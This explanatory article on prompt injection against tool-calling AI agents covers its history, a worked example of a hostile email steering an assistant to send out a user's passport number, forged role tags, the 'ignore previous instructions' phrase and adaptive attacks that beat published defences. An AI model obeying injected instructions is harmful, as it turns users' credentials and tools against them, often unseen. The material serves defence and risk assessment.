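# Prompt injection in AI systems that can call tools: why the risk scores above most organisations' appetite

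## What is prompt injection, and how does a model call tools?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the type of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker puts an instruction into text that the model will process, such as a web page to summarise, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the developer. If the model can only write, the result is a misleading summary or a rude reply, but if other software acts on what the model writes by sending email, running code or moving money, the attacker can do those things too. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, ranked prompt injection the top risk for language-model applications for the third list in a row, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest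 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### One sequence of text

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. An application therefore has to put everything the model needs into one sequence, the model's context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists its contents: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests, the earlier conversation, any content the software has retrieved, and the model's own reasoning.

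Markers called role tags divide this stream into passages and label each one as system, user, tool output and so on. The labels are meant to determine which text takes priority. System prompts outrank user messages, and tool output "should inform but not command", in the words of Ye and colleagues. However, the tags sit in the same stream as the text they label, and a model can still follow an instruction in a passage whose label gives it no authority.

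*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical recruitment system. A developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, then appends each candidate's CV. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. The developer meant the CV as data, but the model receives a single text containing both instructions, and it may follow the candidate's.

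### Where the name came from

Prompt injection became public in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter using GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked the model to translate a passage from English to French. The passage was an instruction to output a taunt instead of translating, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then warned in the prompt that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and told it to ignore them, but GPT-3 still output the taunt.

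The next day, 12 September, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison was concerned that companies were already building products on GPT-3 by joining a prewritten prompt to whatever a customer typed, which left those products open to the same attack. Within the week, strangers exploited a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. They got it to reveal its instructions and to publish a threat against the US president. The bot could only post in public, and anyone who wrote to it could use that ability.

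The AI security company Preamble found the flaw before Goodside did, in tasks where GPT-3 sorted text into categories, and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and kept the matter confidential until 22 September, by which time Goodside's examples had been public for over a week. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and attributes the May report to Jon Cefalu.

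### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the input into the chat box or form that feeds the model, as the people who baited the Twitter bot did.

Indirect prompt injection needs no such access. The attacker writes an instruction into a web page, email, document or other content and waits for a model to retrieve it while working for someone else. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that the attacker may need to control only one resource the system is likely to read, and need not know what task the user has set. The instruction can even be in a file name. Untrusted content is therefore any text reaching the model that an outsider could have written or altered, whether or not it looks suspicious, and that includes most of a typical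 inbox.

A borderline case arises when a user tells the system to complete the to-do list in a file that an outsider can edit. The outsider can make the system do almost anything by adding items to the list. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) excludes this case from the attack it tries to stop, because the user has let the file's contents determine what the system does. The paper contrasts it with a user who asks the system to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's content may properly determine whether Alice or Bob gets the message. Text on the page that causes an email to Carol is an injection, because the user never let the page's content determine that.

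Prompt injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often use the two terms interchangeably, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreaker is a user who tries to get a model past its own safety rules, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. Willison's definition of prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires a developer's trusted prompt to be joined to untrusted text from someone else. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker, and has only made an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary.

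Sources differ on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP's 2026 definition covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This includes most jailbreaks. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 account of prompt injection was close to jailbreaking, and by 2025 it separated direct and indirect techniques more clearly. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text impersonates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt. A count of prompt injections that uses the broad definition may consist largely of jailbreak attempts by chatbot users, so it is a poor measure of the danger to a company whose model can send email.

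### How a model calls tools

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. It can describe sending an email, but, as Anthropic puts it in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, only a tool can perform the action. A tool is a piece of ordinary software, such as a function that queries a database, which the developer has offered to the model. A tool call is the model's structured request to use one. The exchange runs in a loop:

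1. The application sends the model the conversation so far, together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in plain language and the arguments the tool expects. For an email tool these might be a recipient and a body. OpenAI inserts the list into the system message, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, so the model receives even its tools as text.
2. The model produces either an answer or a tool call. The call consists of the tool's name and values for its arguments, in a fixed format that a program can read.
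3. The application reads the call and runs the operation.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. The model produces another tool call, which returns the process to the third step, or a final answer, which ends it.

An agent is a system that repeats this loop until a task is done, with the model choosing each call based on earlier results. Some rounds can run without the developer's code. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web page retrieval, on its own servers, and several searches can happen there before the application receives a response. Text from the open web can therefore enter the context and influence the next call before it reaches any of the developer's code.

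The third step interests attackers because it usually involves somebody's credentials. A mail service will not release messages to an anonymous program, so the user grants access and the service issues an access token, a string of characters that works much like a key card. The software presents the token whenever it carries out a call. With OpenAI, the developer's application supplies the token with each request that uses a protected service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Anthropic also offers a store for tokens. Its *Authenticate with vaults* describes how a developer registers a user's credential once, after which Anthropic's system adds it automatically when the agent connects to the matching service.

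Both companies sensibly leave the token out of the responses they return, which makes it harder to steal. But an attacker who can steer the model's calls doesn't need to steal the token, because the software will present it on the attacker's behalf. The mail service receives a valid request with the user's token, and nothing in the token shows whether the request came from the user's instructions or from text a stranger wrote.

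Developers can require a person to approve a tool call before the software runs it. By default, OpenAI asks for approval before it shares data with a remote MCP server, and each approval covers one call. A developer who trusts the server can turn off this requirement for some or all tools, and the software then runs each of those calls as soon as the model produces it.

He and colleagues write the loop in a compact form that shows where an injection enters. Call the user's task T, the agent's past actions A and the results it has received O. The context at step t is

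Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

and the model, which they treat as a policy π, draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on that context:

Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ)

An indirect injection changes one result, Oₜ, into an altered version, O′ₜ. The next context becomes H′ₜ₊₁, and the same π draws the next action from it. The attacker has changed only one item in the history, leaving the model and the user's request as they were. Because the draw is probabilistic, the same hostile text can fail on one run and succeed on another.

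### An inbox with one hostile email

An email assistant, an example He and colleagues also use, illustrates the sequence. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. The assistant has tools to search and read mail, save a draft and send a message. The software holds a token for the mailbox, and the developer has switched approvals off. Ten of the eleven unread messages are ordinary. The eleventh looks like a supplier's enquiry but contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant, with a request to find the user's passport number and forward it to an outside address.

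The model first produces a call to read the unread mail. The software runs the call with the user's token and adds the text of all eleven messages to the context. The attacker's paragraph is now in the same sequence as the user's request, but it has done no harm so far. If the model treats the paragraph as one more thing to summarise, perhaps remarking that the message looks suspicious, the attack fails.

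If the model follows the paragraph instead, it produces a call to search the mailbox for the passport number. The software runs the search and returns the result. Private information is now in the context, though it has not yet left the user's systems. The model then produces a call to the sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the number in the body. This call is only text, made up of a tool's name and two arguments, and the software could still discard it.

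The model's output takes effect when the software executes that call. The mail service accepts the token and sends the message under the user's name. Any request for approval would have had to come just before the call ran and show the recipient and body to someone who could refuse. After the message is sent, the model can return to the original task and produce a tidy summary, so the user may notice nothing.

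The mail service honoured a valid token and the software carried out a well-formed call, so no component failed in the usual sense. Security engineers know this pattern from older systems as a confused deputy, where someone without certain privileges tricks a program that has them into using them. Kashyap and colleagues draw the same comparison, and David C goes further, calling language models "inherently confusable".

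Removing the sending tool would block this version of the attack, and the assistant does not need that tool because the user asked only for drafts. If the user had also asked it to send the replies, the attacker could have tried to change what a reply said. He et al. distinguish attacks that need an extra tool from those that only change the arguments of a tool already in use. They consider the second kind harder to stop because removing unneeded tools does not help. Information can also leave through a tool that people do not think of as sending anything. OpenAI gives the example of a web page that instructs a model to look up a customer's email address and put it in a web link. When the software fetches the link, whoever runs the linked site receives the email address.

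### Some words for risk

An organisation that wants such an assistant has to decide whether the convenience justifies the risk, and risk managers use a few terms to make that decision. Likelihood is the probability of the bad event, which here means that a hostile email arrives and the model acts on it. Impact is how much harm follows. Many organisations rate both and multiply the ratings to get a risk score. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone counts protective measures, as when the assistant has a sending tool and nobody checks what it sends. Residual risk is what remains after the measures are in place, for instance when a person must approve each outgoing message but sometimes does so without reading it. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its aims, so two companies facing the same residual risk can reasonably make different decisions.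 David C advises the people who own the risk to assume that some risk of prompt injection will always remain, whatever product they buy, and adds that if that remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

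## Why has prompt injection not been fixed inside the model?

David C tells risk owners to expect some prompt injection to remain, and explains why by comparing it with SQL injection, the older attack it was named after. Developers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, but David C argues that a language model has no equivalent.

### What a parameterised query does

SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers find their orders by surname, and the developer builds each command by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks:

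`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Patel'`

A visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the command becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '' OR '1'='1'`

The visitor's first quotation mark closes the space meant for the name, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. One always equals one, so the database returns everybody's orders.

A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the surname separately:

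`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database determines the structure of the command while the question mark is still a placeholder, then compares the visitor's text with the stored surnames. If the visitor types the same string as before, the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds none. Nothing the visitor types can change the command, so the developer doesn't need to predict what attackers will type.

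A developer can write a similar-looking prompt, such as "Score this CV against the job requirements: ?". But the application inserts the CV before sending the prompt, so the model receives the instruction, the CV and any quotation marks around it as one sequence of tokens. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and nothing forces the model to treat the CV differently from the instruction.

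Security engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, the kind of privileged program described in the previous section. David C calls a language model inherently confusable because no such fix is available, and concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made these attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software.

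Another difference is that a database never has to understand the surname, whereas an assistant is useful because it understands what it reads and acts on it. In the earlier example, where a web page's language decides whether Alice or Bob gets an email, the page has to influence the tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data could still corrupt a tool's arguments even if a perfect barrier blocked all outside instructions. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that contains a fraudster's account number, the agent can send the money to the fraudster while following only the user's instruction.

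### Ranking, marking and detecting

Developers have tried three main ways to give models something like the missing boundary. They have trained models to rank instructions by source, marked the untrusted text, and used a separate program to detect attacks.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed the first of these. It compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and suggested training them to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. In one later version of this training, the developer plants an injection in a tool result, lets the agent attempt the user's task, and scores the whole attempt. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the score as

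r = U × (1 − A)

where U is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent earns the reward only by doing the first without the second. Over many attempts, training makes the rewarded behaviour more probable.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that ordinary training data also teach models to give the system prompt more weight, even without special examples, because models nearly always obey it in the conversation logs used for training. This gives attackers a reason to forge the label on a passage. An attack called ChatInject imitates the markers that separate roles, so that a tool result looks like a message from someone more privileged. He, Wang and colleagues tried five prewritten attacks, including ChatInject, on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with instruction ranking. The model carried out the attacker's task in 47% of cases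 on average.

Marking is meant to make the origin of the text more obvious to the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), from Microsoft, describes three methods: putting delimiters around the untrusted text, inserting a special mark throughout it, and encoding it. The model can still understand the text under all three, and the paper reports that attacks succeeded much less often across several tasks. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

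*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper from Google, examines why marking helps. In its version, the software inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body, and the system prompt warns the model about text that looks like this. The researchers found that the markers worked mainly by breaking the attack's key phrases into unfamiliar tokens, and they expected the method to do badly against attacks in some languages. If that is right, the model has not really learned where the text came from, and an attacker needs only a wording that still works when markers split it up. ChatInject seems to survive marking well. In tests by He, Wang and colleagues, it succeeded 46% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, both with and without spotlighting.

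Detectors leave the model unchanged. A detector is a second, usually much smaller model that reads the incoming text and classifies it as safe or unsafe, and the software discards any text the detector flags. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical detector as a version of BERT, an older language model, that developers have trained further on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks.

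Such a detector is good at recognising attacks that resemble its training examples. With a detector called PromptGuard in place, none of the attacks telling Qwen3-4B to ignore its previous instructions succeeded, but 31% succeeded when the attacker added details of the agent's tools to the text. Under the "ignore previous instructions" attack, the agent completed the user's own task only 20% of the time with the detector, compared with 46% without it, because the software discarded the whole document along with the injection.

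A classifier probably cannot avoid this trade-off entirely. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a detector missed a calendar note saying that a new company policy required the assistant to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. A real company might have such a rule. Whether the note is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and its wording reveals neither. A detector strict enough to block it would also block a good deal of ordinary office correspondence. David C similarly points out that a list of forbidden phrases cannot cover the infinitely many ways to reword an attack.

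### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most of these defences looked excellent in their developers' published tests. Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, suspected that the tests were too easy. Developers had usually used a fixed collection of old attacks, while a real attacker can look at the defence, see what fails and try something else.

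The group chose 12 published defences. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four are detectors, and two rely on a secret. MELON, one of the last two, runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call presumably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON treats it as an injection. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly designed to stop jailbreaking, so their results are less informative about the danger to an email assistant.

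In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. The main attack in the agent tests was an automated search in which one language model wrote eight new candidates at a time and another scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The group also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

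More than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to prefer the response that serves the user over the hijacked one, rose from 2% to 96%. The next table gives results for two 2025 models on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. The last column is the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed with no attack present.

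| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
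| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so those results alone would have made every defence look perfect. The adaptive search then broke between 47% and 75% of the same scenarios. PIGuard, another detector, held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half. On a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, the search broke 76% of the scenarios defended by MELON when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. With that knowledge, the search found texts that told the model to ignore the injected instruction if it was only summarising, so the suspicious call appeared in one run and not the other.

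These percentages count a scenario as broken if a single attempt succeeds, so they don't measure the chance that any one hostile email works. In the competition, human participants broke all 29 scenarios that the automated search also attacked, while the search broke 69% of them, but most individual submissions failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. A defence like that would probably stop most casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for this purpose. But they tested whether a determined attacker with plenty of computing power could get through, and they gave that attacker a lot of help, including the detectors' confidence scores.

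Other groups ran similar tests in 2026 with different attacks and found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though it was smaller in some cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, reached a success rate of 95% on GPT-5-nano, where every fixed attack had failed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well nine configurations kept secrets over more than 20,000 attacks. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, and the only defence that did not leak was a filter outside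 the model, in the application's own code.

Some newer training methods have done better. *SecOPD* (2026) gives the model feedback on individual tokens rather than a single score for the whole attempt. Under PISmith's attack, a Qwen3.6-27B model trained this way failed 9.0% of the time, against 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Part of that improvement depended on the choice of attack. When He, Wang and colleagues attacked SecOPD with two other search methods, they broke 15% and 30% of their test cases, still well below the 40% and 70% for the undefended model.

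### Thousands of copies of the same trick

To train on more attacks, developers can run an automated attacker against their own agent, save every injection that works and retrain the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues reported that training on a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker agent.

The researchers compared two automated attackers, PISmith and an earlier tool called RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training either copy. They recorded the rate for whichever method did best. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection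 failed in 47.5% of cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed in 27.5%.

Both figures come from trained agents, so the experiment does not show that training made an agent weaker than it was before. It was also small, with only 40 test cases, so the gap is 19 hijackings against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked those cases because simple attacks already worked on them. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the agent copies recorded examples of good behaviour. The larger collection did worse in three of the four settings, but apart from the first result the differences were only one or two cases out of 40. The finding is suggestive, and its main value is the explanation the researchers went on to test.

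Their explanation is that the automated attacker repeats itself. It earns a reward for any injection that works, so once it finds a good trick, such as announcing that the user's task is already complete, it can use that trick on every task. Both tools have some protection against this, based on differences in wording, but RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these injections may see thousands of them but only a few distinct tricks.

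To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies and measured how well those strategies accounted for a new family of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the early stages. They then built an attacker with an extra reward:

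r = success × (1 − E)

Here E is the share of the injection that already known strategies explain. The attacker gets nearly the full bonus for a new kind of trick that works, but almost none for rewording a familiar one. This attacker's collection reached about 0.60, and the agents trained on it had the lowest failure rates in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%.

It was also the largest of the three collections, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B. So a large training set is not harmful in itself, and the number of attacks an agent has trained on is a poor guide to how safe it is. He, Wang and colleagues add that they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause.

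The complete method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Attackers who could rewrite an injection about 250 times then succeeded in between 0% and 10% of cases on three models. Against GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two attack searches succeeded in 92.5% of cases before the extra training and 10% after it. The agents also continued to complete ordinary tasks, which matters because an agent can resist every injection by refusing to work. One of the simpler training methods had cut Llama's success on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%.

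### Could failures become rare?

These results make "never" look too strong if it means that training cannot help much. OpenAI has the best evidence that training helps. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a changing group of defending models. The attacker could alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, and received a reward when its injection worked. The defenders received a reward for resisting the injection and finishing the original task. As the defenders learned to resist one trick, the attacker had to find another, so the training examples kept getting harder. OpenAI used about as much computing power on the attacker as on the later training stages of a recent GPT-5 model.

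It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack imitates the model's own private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. When these attacks arrived in the chat, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In scenarios left out of the training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's methods. On other attacks and scenarios that the researchers had held back, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

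Another approach is to change the model's architecture so that it represents instructions and data differently. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the word "send" normally gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so the model can distinguish data from instructions starting at its first layer. The software applies the rotation, so an attacker can't forge it by typing. This lowered the success rate of attacks without any safety training. However, the experiments covered only single exchanges, which are shorter and simpler than an agent's loop. The rotated tokens also still pass through the same layers as the instructions, so the model can still follow an instruction that is marked as data.

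Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that some uncertainty must remain. Imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a passage and has to guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

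P = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two kinds of representation are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best observer is wrong 1% of the time, and the error disappears only at 1. Pant and colleagues add that training covers a finite number of examples while an attacker can encode the same request in endless ways, so training can't guarantee that every version will fail.

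The proof is narrower than its conclusion may sound. The overlap is certain for the initial embeddings, but the proof only assumes it in the deeper layers, where the model has combined each token with its context. The proof also sets no minimum error rate, so the rate could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. It does not cover designs that process instructions and data in separate encoders, block untrusted text from influencing certain parts of the computation, or leave the decision about tool calls to other software. It is therefore fair to say that training alone can "never" provide a guarantee against prompt injection in models of the present design, but the proof does not establish how often those models will fail or rule out a guarantee in a different kind of model.

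A model with a low failure rate would stop most opportunistic attacks and force serious attackers to make many attempts, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. But it would not provide the kind of protection that a parameterised query does. Suppose an injection succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and an attacker sends it to 1,000 assistants. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since many of those assistants may run on the same model. A text that fails on one may fail on all of them, but an attacker who finds a text that works can reuse it everywhere. A low average failure rate on a test set therefore offers little assurance against attackers who can choose the texts that work.

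A measured rate also depends on the attacker used. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training defence, tested its models against PISmith. In most configurations PISmith never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

Google DeepMind's experiments show why that was sensible. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set groups of 16 cooperating agents to attack Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios. The attacks had harmless goals, and the defences outside the model were switched off. Agents running on any of three weaker Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the maximum of 320.

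## How does tool access make the worst outcome critical?

The same language model can write summaries in one product and pay suppliers in another, so the harm a prompt injection can do depends partly on the tools the system can call. According to David C, once a system calls tools based on a model's output, the impact of an injection rises to the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. Someone assessing an email assistant would therefore list its tools and ask what an attacker could do with them using the company's credentials. For many assistants, the worst case is a loss that the company could not easily absorb or undo, which is roughly what risk managers mean by "critical".

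David C's rule gives an upper limit on impact and doesn't account for the difficulty of an attack, which affects its likelihood. An attacker who plants text in a web page usually has to steer the agent through each step without seeing what the last one returned. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which an older model carried out some hostile tasks much more often than others. Attempts to steal a large amount of data had a low success rate, but CAISI still advised developers to take them seriously because such a theft would do far more damage than a stray email.

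### Whose authority, and whose wishes

The rule assumes that the attacker gains use of the tools despite the organisation's permission checks. An older story about a confused deputy explains why those checks pass.

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user named the billing file as the destination for the output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write to that directory.

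Hardy traces the accident to the compiler having two permissions, its own to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output, with no way to indicate which one it was using. The system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user could.

An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email acts with the authority of the user or the organisation, but does what the email's author wants. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The token is genuine, the developer chose to offer the tool, and the user may be entitled to do what the agent is doing.

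Prompt injection is a harder problem than Hardy's confused deputy because limiting an agent to its user's permissions doesn't always prevent harm. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, close to the original, for an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent can open the personnel database but the employee can't, so the agent should run the query with the employee's permissions, and the database would then refuse. That remedy doesn't help a finance manager whose AI assistant is hijacked by a hostile email. The manager is allowed to read contracts, send messages and approve payments, so every call the assistant makes is within the manager's permissions. *Silent Egress* (2026) distinguishes the traditional case, where it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, from the case of an agent, where it is unclear what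 that person intended.

A check against the rights of the email's author would catch the attack, since a stranger has no rights in the company's systems. David C recommends designing systems this way, so that a model reading a stranger's text has only the stranger's privileges. Common software for building agents does not do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks calls that break it. A refund tool might check that the amount is a number and the destination is text, but a fraudster's account number would pass that check.

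To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a tool call that a hijacked model might produce, changing the account where a merchant receives its money. LangChain ran the call, and the attacker's account replaced the merchant's. The merchant was a mock-up and the prewritten call stood in for a model's output, so the demonstration shows what happens after an injection succeeds, not how often injections succeed. Developers can add their own checks, and the audit did not cover any that Stripe may run on its servers.

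Audit logs may be of little help even after an attack. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the changes and payments appear in the audit log as a trusted agent's normal activity.

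### What a stranger could do with each tool

The rule is easier to apply when tools are grouped by what they let an attacker do. The table gives the worst plausible result for each group, assuming the tool has broad access.

| What the tool does | Examples | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads private data | Searching mail, files or a customer database | Secrets enter the model's context, where another tool can send them out |
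| Sends data out | Email, web requests, posts | Mass theft of data, or fraud under the user's name |
| Changes records | Editing contracts, deleting files | The organisation loses records or relies on false ones |
| Pays | Transfers, refunds, payout settings | Money goes to the attacker, up to whatever limit applies |
| Runs code | A command line, a script runner | The attacker controls the machine and can attack others from it |
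| Changes permissions | Resetting passwords, adding users, sharing folders | The attacker gets an account or access that outlasts the injection |

Several of these need only office software. CAISI told a test agent to email the five largest files in a user's cloud storage to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and send the user a ransom demand. In another task, the agent had to email everyone the user was meeting that day, addressing each by name, with a link presented as meeting notes. Unlike ordinary phishing emails, which come from unfamiliar addresses, these would come from a colleague's real account on the day of a real meeting.

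Running code can make the rest of the list irrelevant. CAISI gave the agent a command line and an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has their own program on the user's computer and no longer needs the model. Any limits the developer placed on the other tools may not apply to that program. A tool that changes permissions has a similar effect, since an attacker with a working login can come back later, see the result of each action and choose the next one. The attacker then literally has the "direct access" in David C's rule.

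An attacker can benefit from deleting records even when they contain no secrets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any part of a company's file system. An insider asks it to apply a security patch to every machine and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider gave this instruction directly, but an indirect injection could contain the same instruction, and the company would lose the evidence it needed to investigate.

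### The lethal trifecta

Checking an agent for three capabilities is a quicker test for the risk of data theft than going through every tool. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instruction, fetch something secret and send it to the attacker. If the agent never reads untrusted content, the instruction cannot reach it. Without access to private data, it has little worth stealing, and without a way to communicate externally, it cannot send the data out.

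People can give an agent a dangerous combination of tools without noticing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects one agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Each connection is useful for daily work. But customers can write to the support system, so a hostile ticket could lead the agent to take figures from the warehouse and email them out.

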